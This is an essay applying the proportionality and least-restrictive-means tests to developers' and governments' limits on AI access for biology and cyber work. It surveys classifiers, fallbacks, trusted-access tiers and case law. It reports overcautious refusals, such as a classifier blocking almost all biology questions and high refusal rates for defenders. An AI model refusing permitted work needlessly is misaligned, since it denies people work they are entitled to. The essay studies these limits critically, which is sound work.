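# Proportionality and least-restrictive-means tests for limits on access to AI capabilities

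## Limits on access to AI, and the four questions the test asks

An access limit is any measure that keeps some people from using a capability of an AI system. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, set such limits on their own products, and governments have begun to impose them too. The worry is that a few people might misuse the capability to make a weapon or break into computers. The developer usually cannot tell those few from the much larger number of legitimate users, who want the same capability for lawful and harmless work.

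The proportionality test consists of four questions that courts in many countries ask about a measure that restricts a right. Is its aim legitimate? Does it help to achieve that aim? Would something less restrictive achieve it as well? Do its benefits outweigh the burden on the people it restricts? German administrative courts developed the idea in the late nineteenth century to limit police powers, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later extended it to laws that limit fundamental rights. The test can also be used to judge a company's decision to stop its model from answering questions about viruses, even where no court could hold the company accountable for that decision.

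### One capability, two uses

A capability is dual-use if people can use it for good or harm, and biology is the clearest case. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted the pathogen or the poison to cause harm would need much of the same help. Anthropic gave both examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why it restricts biology on its Claude Fable 5 model.

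In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported asking models to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The company's top models beat specialised protein models, though nobody had trained them for this task. Anthropic noted that the same skill could help malicious users design dangerous viruses.

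In software too, defenders and attackers do the same work until they find a flaw, which the defender wants to patch and the attacker wants to exploit. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. A security professional checking an employer's systems could ask exactly the same question as a criminal, and the developer often lacks the context to tell them apart. Skilled attackers can also disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

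How much danger a limit can remove depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm that access adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other AI models. If a model only repeats what any library holds, withholding it burdens legitimate users and hardly slows malicious ones. Anthropic's case for restricting Fable 5 is based on its finding that the model could give a malicious user biological capabilities available nowhere else.

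### From withholding a model to watching its use

Limits differ in how much they close off. From the widest to the narrowest, there are five kinds:

1. A developer or a government withholds the whole model. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. In June 2026 a US government order also took two Anthropic models offline after their launch.
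2. The developer gives the model only to selected organisations. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2* as its most capable model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, goes to organisations that the company has vetted.
3. The developer blocks a subject for all ordinary users. The Claude Fable models, which anyone can use, block questions from professional biology and drug development, as Anthropic confirmed in August 2026.
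4. The developer blocks single kinds of request and leaves the rest of the subject open. With Claude Fable 5.1, as Anthropic explained in *Made with Fable 5.1*, users can search software for vulnerabilities but cannot write exploits, the code that turns a vulnerability into a break-in.
5. The developer allows the use and monitors it. Customers of the Mythos models must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

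Monitoring can still result in a block. According to *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was trained to apply stricter refusals to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Some unreleased models don't belong in the first group. The news outlet Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff use heavily. But the company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions. If a company withholds a model because it was only ever a prototype, there is no protective aim to test.

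One model can also be subject to several kinds of limit at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a vetted laboratory and a member of the public can send it the same question and get different treatment. The breadth of a limit is a poor guide to how much any one person loses by it. A block on advanced virology barely affects a novelist, but for a virologist it comes close to withholding the whole model.

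### Classifiers, fallbacks and vetting

Developers use a safety classifier, a smaller AI system, to detect and block requests or answers that appear dangerous. The classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

With a given classifier, a developer can reduce one of the two mistakes only by making more of the other. If all requests were lined up from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, the classifier's boundary would fall somewhere between. Moving the boundary toward the harmless end catches more disguised weapon work, but also more homework. Many developers would rather err on that side, so they deliberately block a strip of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it made the margin so wide that the classifier caught almost every biology question. To reduce both mistakes,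 a developer has to build a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

A system can respond to a blocked request with a fallback, passing it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 sent such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The loss is small for a student asking about cell division but larger for a scientist whose task the weaker model cannot do. Anthropic reported early data in which more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology or hacking, so it doesn't show how often working biologists were blocked.

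For people in that position, developers run trusted access programmes, which give vetted people or organisations capabilities that the public does not get. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and follows one publicly known software flaw through them. The standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server, but it would not try the attack on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger verification, wrote a program for attacking live targets and showed that it worked by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from using the models to steal credentials or deploy malware.

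Access to Daybreak, OpenAI's current programme for security work, requires an application. OpenAI considers factors such as the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risk, and it does not approve everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can also create "high friction" for some biology researchers doing beneficial work.

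### The four steps, on an invented case

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help someone make a nerve agent, and responds by blocking all chemistry questions from all users.

The danger is plausible. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2021 two researchers used MegaSyn, an AI system for discovering drugs, after reversing the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, including some it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

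In the first step, whoever judges the limit has to identify its purpose and decide whether that kind of purpose can justify restricting people at all. The chemistry block passes this step because preventing a chemical attack obviously can justify restrictions. A limit meant to spare the company an embarrassing headline would probably fail.

The next requirement is suitability, which means that the limit must help to achieve its aim. This is fairly easy to satisfy. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the European Union's version of the test to the safety evaluations that regulators can demand of AI companies, and they read this step as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness. The developer in the example can point out that the block deprives a would-be poisoner of patient, knowledgeable help. A critic can reply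 that the MegaSyn researchers worked with public data and software, and that instructions are no use without the ingredients. But the block only has to reduce the danger to some degree, so it passes this step too unless the marginal risk is close to nothing.

The next question is whether the limit is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well. US courts ask a related question when they look for the "least restrictive means". Mougán and colleagues illustrate this step with a sledgehammer cracking a nut. A gentler measure that lets more weapon work through does not count as an alternative. For models like MegaSyn, Anderljung and Hazell suggested a filter on compounds above a set level of toxicity, an approval process for researchers who need those compounds to develop countermeasures, and a log of who produced what. If the developer could adapt such measures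 to its own model and they would stop the nerve agent just as reliably, the chemistry block fails this step, because it also stops a child from asking why iron rusts and adds no protection by doing so.

The last step, balancing, applies only if no narrower measure protects as well. It involves judging whether the good the limit does outweighs the burden on those it restricts. For the block, this means comparing the deaths it might prevent, discounted by how unlikely they are, with the loss of a useful tool for students, pharmacists and materials engineers. According to Mougán and colleagues, a measure fails this step if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit.

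The steps come in this order, and a limit that fails any one of them fails the test. A limit that is wider than necessary fails even if its aim is very important. The order can also avoid a difficult comparison. If a filter would work as well as the chemistry block, the block fails before anyone has to weigh lost chemistry lessons against prevented attacks.

### What the steps add to a sum of costs and benefits

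Much of this resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and for AI limits Anderljung and Hazell supply a formula for one. They multiply two ratios. The first compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the legitimate uses. The second measures how well the limit hits the misuses and spares the rest. If every block removes the full harm or value of the request, the product comes to this:

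(number of misuses × harm of each × share blocked) ÷ (number of uses × value of each × share blocked)

Above 1, the limit prevents more harm than it destroys value.

To illustrate the chemistry case with invented figures, suppose that in a month the model receives a million harmless chemistry questions, each worth $1 to the person asking, and ten from someone working on a weapon, each carrying an expected harm of $500,000. The total block stops all of these questions, so it prevents $5 million of harm and destroys $1 million of value, a ratio of 5. A filter that catches all ten dangerous questions but only 2% of the harmless ones prevents the same harm and destroys only $20,000 of value, a ratio of 250. Someone who looked only at the total block's ratio would approve the block, but it fails the proportionality test at necessity because the filter prevents as much harm while stopping far fewer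 harmless questions.

Cost-benefit analysis would also choose the filter in this example, so an economist could fairly object that the test is just a poor version of that method. But the two methods can count different benefits. If the chemistry block also saved the developer $2 million in computing costs, cost-benefit analysis would count the saving in the block's favour. A judge applying the test would ignore it, because saving the company money was not the aim that justified the restriction.

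They also differ when the filter is slightly worse than the block and catches, say, nine of the ten dangerous questions. Because the filter no longer protects as well, the total block passes the necessity step and the result depends on balancing. Taken as a whole, the block passes that step too, since it prevents $5 million of harm for $1 million. It fails when compared with the filter, because intercepting one more question prevents another $500,000 of harm but costs legitimate users another $980,000 in lost answers.

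## How courts and treaties word the test, and whom it binds

One court might accept a filter that catches nine of ten dangerous chemistry questions as an alternative to a total block, while another might not. Judges also differ in how much evidence they demand from a government and how readily they trust its predictions. Most versions of the test bind only governments, although companies set most of the limits on access to AI.

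### Canada: R v Oakes

Police in Ontario found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Oakes said that he had bought ten vials for $150 for his own use and that the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. Simple possession carried up to seven years in prison, while possession for trafficking carried up to life. Under the Narcotic Control Act, a court that found possession had to presume that the drugs were for trafficking unless the accused proved otherwise.

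In *R v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law that presumed anyone caught with an illegal drug meant to traffic it unless they proved otherwise. Chief Justice Brian Dickson found that the law violated the presumption of innocence, then asked whether the government could justify the violation. The test he applied became the standard one in Canada. The aim must be "pressing and substantial". The measure must be rationally connected to the aim and impair the right "as little as possible", and its effects must be proportionate to the aim. The government must prove all this on the balance of probabilities. Reducing drug trafficking was clearly important enough, but the law failed on rational connection because having a few grams of a drug does not suggest that someone sells it.

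Few laws fail the rational connection step today. Judges have called it "not particularly onerous", according to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law. A government only has to show that it is reasonable to suppose the limit may help achieve its aim.

Judges have also adjusted the demand for minimal impairment. The Department of Justice Canada explains that a government may choose from a range of reasonable options and need not accept a less effective one. But an alternative does not have to be exactly as effective as the chosen measure, because judges ask whether it would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". The filter that misses one dangerous question in ten could meet that standard, in which case the total block would fail at necessity instead of reaching the balancing stage. The government's best reply would be that a filter does not really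 achieve the aim if the one question it misses could lead to a mass killing.

Canadian judges rarely decide a case by balancing. The guide lists only one case, *R v K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure passed every earlier step and failed at balancing. Parliament had applied new restrictions to sex offenders who committed their crimes before the law changed. The court rejected a retrospective ban on contact with children but upheld one on using the internet, largely because technology had changed so fast that the old law did not cover new dangers. A government defending a hurried AI limit would probably cite that part of the judgment.

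The government must also defend the purpose it had when it adopted the measure, so it could not restrict a model to prevent cyberattacks and later justify the restriction by citing biological risks. Judges defer more when the science is in dispute and the law has to reconcile many interests, as would often be the case for restrictions based on forecasts of AI misuse. They usually defer much less in a criminal prosecution, where the state confronts one individual.

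### The EU Charter and the UN covenant

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, a limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, genuinely serve the general interest or other people's rights, and respect the "essence" of the right. This last condition goes beyond the four questions, because a measure that empties a right of its content fails however much good it does. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. A ban on one AI model would hardly do that to a right, as long as people could still read, publish and use other models.

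EU judges examine necessity more or less closely depending on the subject. In complex technical and economic matters, they usually overturn a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", but they are much stricter about serious intrusions on privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store data about almost everyone's communications, including people with no link to serious crime. A law that required AI developers to store every user's prompts would face the same objection, even though monitoring is the narrowest kind of access limit by other criteria.

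The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds more than 170 states. Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information", and its third paragraph allows restrictions only if they have a basis in law and are necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Preventing a chemical attack easily falls within these purposes.

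The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the covenant, explained in General Comment No. 34 (2011) that a "necessary" restriction must be the least intrusive instrument that might achieve its protective function. The state must also show the precise nature of the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat.

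A broad limit on AI would have difficulty meeting this wording. A government could easily connect a request for a nerve agent recipe to a threat, but not a student's question about cell division. *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, finds that the link also weakens when governments act further from the user. For instance, export controls on computing hardware can cut off scientists in countries that have nothing to do with the security concern. The General Comment also rejects generic bans on websites and similar systems in favor of restrictions on particular content. If the committee treated an AI model as such a system, a state would find it much harder to justify taking the model offline than blocking some kinds of request.

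The committee does not allow states a margin of discretion on these points, but it cannot enforce its views. China has signed the covenant but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main articles would not by themselves create rights people could enforce in American courts.

Canada, the EU and the covenant add a requirement of legality. People must be able to find the rule that restricts them and understand it well enough to follow it. A ban on "dangerous biological assistance" might be too vague for a virologist to know which questions it covers, and a confidential letter to a developer would leave users with no rule to read.

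### Three American tests

The US Constitution has no general clause on limiting rights. In First Amendment free speech cases, judges first classify the restriction, and that classification often decides the case.

Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that single out speech for its content. The government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a law that made cable companies either fully block sexual channels or show them only at night, because pictures and sound sometimes leaked into the homes of people who had not subscribed. Another provision already let any household have a channel blocked for free. Fewer than one in 200 households had asked for this, so the government argued that the alternative did not work. Five of the nine justices disagreed, because people might not have known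 about the option or minded the channels, and the government had not proved that a well-publicised version would fail.

On the same reasoning, a government that banned a model from answering biology questions could not assume that a narrower filter would fail. But governments sometimes win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court gave weight to the government's judgment about security. The same deference could help a government that wants to stop a model from teaching dangerous skills.

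Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that restrict speech for reasons other than its content. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that limited noise by requiring bands at a Central Park venue to use the city's sound equipment and technician. Such a rule is narrowly tailored if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it and it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It can pass this test even if a less restrictive measure exists.

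In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court used that condition to strike down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law also stopped those who wanted to talk quietly with patients. All nine justices voted against it. The state had not seriously tried narrower tools, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors, and the majority would not accept a broad ban just because it was easier to enforce.

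Suppose two chemistry filters both catch every dangerous question, but one wrongly blocks 2% of harmless questions and the other blocks 1%. A law requiring the 2% filter should fail strict scrutiny, because the 1% filter restricts less and protects equally well. The law might survive intermediate scrutiny, since a difference of one percentage point may not be "substantial". A total block on chemistry questions should fail both tests if either filter exists.

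The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in two 2025 cases that are useful precedents for governments that want to limit access to AI. In *TikTok v. Garland*, it upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They accepted the aim of keeping data on 170 million American users from China, and they deferred to Congress's judgment that measures such as disclosure rules would not be enough. A government could defend a ban on a Chinese chatbot with the same argument.

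*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see the material, but the six-justice majority considered the check only an incidental burden on them, because the state was using its power to keep the material from children. A government could similarly argue that nobody has a right to help with making a weapon, so checking the identity of people who ask biology questions only incidentally burdens those with legitimate purposes. But the majority relied on a long tradition of age limits, and a document can prove a person's age but not a chemist's good intentions. A law that listed forbidden subjects for a model would also look much more like a content restriction, which would invite strict scrutiny.

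A prior restraint stops speech before it reaches an audience, rather than punishing it afterward. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of laws to constrain dangerous AI, distinguishes an outright ban on publication from a licensing scheme. Judges presume that a ban is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did temporarily stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, which left little to protect.

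Courts can uphold licensing if it comes with enough procedural protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a law requiring government approval before a model's release, but expect a scheme to classify AI research as secret to face the heavier presumption. Even under a licensing law, a refusal would affect the developer much as a ban would.

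### Whether a refused answer interferes with a right

These tests apply only if the limit interferes with a right. If a government stops a virologist from using Claude, the virologist may not have lost anything the law protects.

The best argument for a right relies on the First Amendment rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. Many of the senders were foreign and had no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who wanted to read their publications did. Mark and Scher cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who has noted that the First Amendment protects the speech of foreign propagandists and even dead people because listeners benefit. On this view, the virologist's right does not depend on whether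 Claude is a speaker.

In the encryption cases of the 1990s, courts considered whether software could count as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules treated such programs as munitions, so he needed a licence to publish the code. A federal district court sided with him, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The panel confined its ruling to source code, which programmers read and discuss. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

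In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online. Officials said he could export a book chapter containing code in print but would need a licence to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment covers source code because it communicates ideas about programming. But the court said the government could also consider what the code does when someone runs it.

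Mark and Scher extend this distinction to AI. They argue that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the numbers set in training, because nobody reads trillions of weights for the ideas in them. In their view, it probably also protects a model's answers, as the speech of the people who use the model rather than of the model itself. If they are right, a ban on publishing weights would be much easier to defend than a ban on answering questions.

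No court has resolved whether chatbot answers are speech. A mother sued Character.AI in Florida after her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* In another case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a man plan the attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not excuse OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

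Minnesota's law against AI "nudification" comes closer to an access limit because it forbids companies to let users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The AI company xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech based on its content and is too broad. In September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it in October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Neither order settles whether generating an image is speech.

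Opponents of First Amendment protection for AI output argue that a language model strings words together by probability and intends to communicate nothing. Technology companies reply that courts already protect video games and the algorithms that moderate social media. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that people are better off under that rule than under one that lets the government decide what a model may answer. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejects the companies' broadest claims but shares some of this worry. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), she said government control over the information people see is probably the largest danger in this area, and she warned against treating either everything or nothing about AI as speech.

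Another view is that access to a model is only a commercial service, like renting computing power, so a government that restricts it is regulating trade rather than speech. American judges uphold almost any rational regulation of trade. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* supports part of this description, because users receive answers without seeing the weights or the code, and US export officials have classed cloud computing as a service outside their rules. But the essay uses the point against the government, since a service that releases no technology may not be an export. It also notes that the answers are arguably "informational materials", which Congress exempted from sanctions to protect free access to information. Legion LegalTech has made that argument in a lawsuit.

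The commercial view doesn't explain why selling information should remove its protection, since bookshops sell information too. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop over prostitution on its premises without First Amendment review, because the state's reason had nothing to do with the books. By contrast, a government that stops a model from explaining how viruses spread does so because of what the answer contains. The commercial view is more convincing when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf. A ban on a model breaking into servers restricts conduct, even if the user gave the order in English.

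Some information loses its protection because of how people use it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. A law aimed only at people who knowingly seek help with a weapon would therefore restrict little or no protected speech. A broader law is harder to judge because it also blocks legitimate users.

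European and international law make it easier to identify a right that limits on AI access might infringe. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information through any medium. The EU Charter protects scientific research, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A European scientist could rely on these provisions without proving that AI output counts as speech. However, none of them guarantees access to a particular company's best model, so a court could still consider the loss of access minor if other tools would do the same work.

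### Whom the test binds

The constitutional and treaty tests bind states. A virologist could challenge a law that made Anthropic block biology questions, but if Anthropic blocks the same questions by choice, it violates no constitutional right in the United States or Canada. The American right to receive speech does not give the virologist a claim against Anthropic either, because courts tie that right to a willing speaker.

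A government cannot escape the test by threatening a company in private. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade a company, but it can be hard to tell persuasion from coercion when a developer consults officials before a release and then restricts its model.

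The developer may even have a right to refuse to answer questions. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated platforms' decisions to block speech as protected by the First Amendment. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for denying the same protection to recommendations. If judges apply the court's reasoning on blocking to chatbots, the government would have to justify a law that forced developers to answer more questions.

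German courts go further than American ones by letting fundamental rights influence contracts between private parties. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice rejected Facebook's terms on removing posts and suspending accounts. It held that the company must tell users when it deletes a post, and must normally warn them before suspending their account, give reasons and let them respond. A German scientist might ask for similar treatment from an AI developer that suspends their account over biology questions, but the judgment concerned a large social network, and its reasoning may not carry over.

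Two EU laws also impose a form of proportionality directly on companies. Article 6(4) of the Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms, to let people install other companies' apps. A gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures against apps that endanger the integrity of the device or operating system, but must justify them. It may also offer tools that help users protect their security, but not as default settings.

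*What Triggers the Gate?* (Liduma, 2026) applies this article to Alphabet's new rule for Android phones. Since 30 September 2026, people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have ordinarily had to go through a one-day procedure to install an app from a developer who has not registered with Alphabet. The company plans to extend the rule worldwide in 2027. Liduma proposes testing a measure by keeping the code the same and changing the developer. If the outcome changes, the measure depends on who the developer is, not on what the code does. It then cannot count as protecting the device's integrity unless the developer's identity is evidence about that particular code. On this reading, the rule would break EU law if applied by default.

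Article 6(4) would protect someone who wanted to install an AI app that a gatekeeper had blocked, but it would not require the AI developer to answer a question. Liduma's test also works badly for dual-use requests, because trusted access programmes have to consider who is asking.

Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their terms of use, with regard for users' fundamental rights. It covers restrictions on information that users provide, which could include prompts, so a classifier that blocks prompts might fall under the article. But the Act was written for services that transmit or store other people's content, and a chatbot composes its own. The argument that the Act applies is stronger for a chatbot that works as a search engine. The article also concerns how a company applies its rules,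 so one could argue that the company can still choose strict ones.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover every company in every country, but no court enforces them. Under them, companies should find out how their activities harm human rights, prevent or reduce that harm, and help remedy it. For an AI developer, the rights at stake conflict, since a dangerous answer could threaten lives and a needless refusal could hold up research. The principles do not prescribe the four-step test, though a company that takes both harms seriously will need some way to decide between them.

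### The test as a voluntary standard

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on posts, already applies the covenant's test to a private company. In 2021, in one of its first cases, it reviewed the removal of a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. An automated system had removed the post because the photos showed nipples, and had missed the words "breast cancer" in the image. The board found the removal neither necessary nor proportionate, and recommended that Meta detect text in images better and tell users when a decision was automated. A classifier that blocks a harmless biology question makes a similar mistake.

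One reason for AI developers to follow this example is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so users often cannot go elsewhere. It is also useful to ask developers whether a limit is necessary because only they have the evidence to answer, such as how many harmless requests a classifier blocks and which narrower versions they tried.

However, a developer is not a government and cannot fine or imprison anyone. Nobody expects a publisher of chemistry textbooks to justify leaving out a chapter. A company may limit access to avoid lawsuits or save computing power, which are ordinary business reasons even though they would not justify a state in restricting speech. A full assessment might also delay an urgent safeguard. Perhaps the most serious objection to applying the test to a company is that the company would judge itself. It could call a commercial decision "proportionate"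 and gain the authority of a legal term without review by an independent judge.

These objections are strongest against requiring a company to justify every refusal. They barely weaken the case for a necessity test, because blocking a harmless question when a narrower filter would protect just as well deprives the user of something and makes nobody safer, whatever the developer's legal status. A developer could reasonably apply the test to limits it defends on safety grounds and remain free to make other choices for business reasons, as long as it tells users which limits are which. The danger of a company judging its own limits is a good reason for outside review, and the Oversight Board shows that a company can set up such a review.

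The table compares the legal versions.

| Version | What counts as "necessary" | Who must prove it | How much judges defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, *Oakes* | Nothing less restrictive would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner" | The government, on the balance of probabilities | More on complex policy, less in criminal cases |
| EU Charter, Article 52(1) | Nothing less restrictive would achieve the aim as well | The authority that relies on the limit | Widely on technical and economic choices, little on serious intrusions on privacy |
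| UN covenant, Article 19(3) | The least intrusive instrument that might work, against a specific threat | The state | The committee allows no margin of discretion but cannot enforce its views |
| US strict scrutiny | The least restrictive means | The government | Little, though more on national security |
| US intermediate scrutiny | The aim would suffer without the measure, which does not burden substantially more speech than necessary | The government | Considerably, above all on predictions about security |
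| US ban on publication (prior restraint) | Only the ban would prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm | The government, against a presumption that the ban is invalid | Very little |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(4) | "Strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the device or its user | The company | The European Commission assesses the company's reasons first, and EU judges can review its decision |

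## Whether a limit reduces the danger

Every version of the test begins with the purpose of the limit. Developers who restrict biology and hacking usually say they want to stop people from making weapons that could kill on a large scale and from attacking infrastructure such as power grids. Anthropic gives both reasons in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A limit that really serves one of these purposes passes the first step. But a company might also cite safety to protect its market, and a government might cite it to punish a developer or help a rival.

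### How a test for pretext works

A pretext is a respectable reason that hides the real one. Judges infer the real reason from what the decision-makers did and said. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The US Supreme Court listed evidence that can reveal an improper motive, including the events that led to the decision, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time. If challengers prove that an improper motive played a part, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

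In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. But he had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, and his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived".

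Safety is a less convincing explanation for an access limit if a government restricts one company's model and leaves equally dangerous ones alone. This matters for the US order of June 2026 because other models matched the behaviour that prompted it.

One of Anthropic's limits is hard to classify as a safety measure or a commercial one. When the company launched Fable 5, it reduced the model's help with developing frontier language models, for example with designing AI chips. In the explanation quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, Anthropic gave the safety reason that recent models can speed up their own development, and added that its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, which is a commercial reason. Users would not see when this limit applied, although they did see the limits on biology and hacking. Zvi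 Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic withdrew the hidden version within 48 hours.

If the danger is that AI speeds up AI development, Anthropic's own research adds to it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic could reply that it can monitor and stop its own work but not a rival's. A sceptical judge would want evidence of that, and would ask whether the company also restricts university researchers who don't compete with it. A limit can protect both the public and a company's market, so showing that Anthropic benefits isn't enough to discredit the limit.

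### What access adds

A limit with a sincere aim must still help to achieve it, and it can remove no more danger than the marginal risk:

marginal risk = (probability of harm with access − probability of harm without access) × severity

Both probabilities assume that people can use every other available tool. Suppose that a mass poisoning would kill 500 people, and that the chance of one in a given year is 1% if people have search engines, textbooks and older models, and 1.4% if they also have a new model. The expected toll with the new model is seven deaths a year, but only two of them result from access to it (0.004 × 500). If somebody then publishes a free model that raises the 1% to 1.3%, the marginal risk falls to half a death a year. If the free model is as good as the restricted one, the marginal risk is zero.

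A limit removes only part of this risk if some people get around it. If it stops half of the would-be poisoners, it prevents one death a year instead of two. The formula is harder to apply to very rare, very large harms, because a tiny error in the probabilities can change the answer completely.

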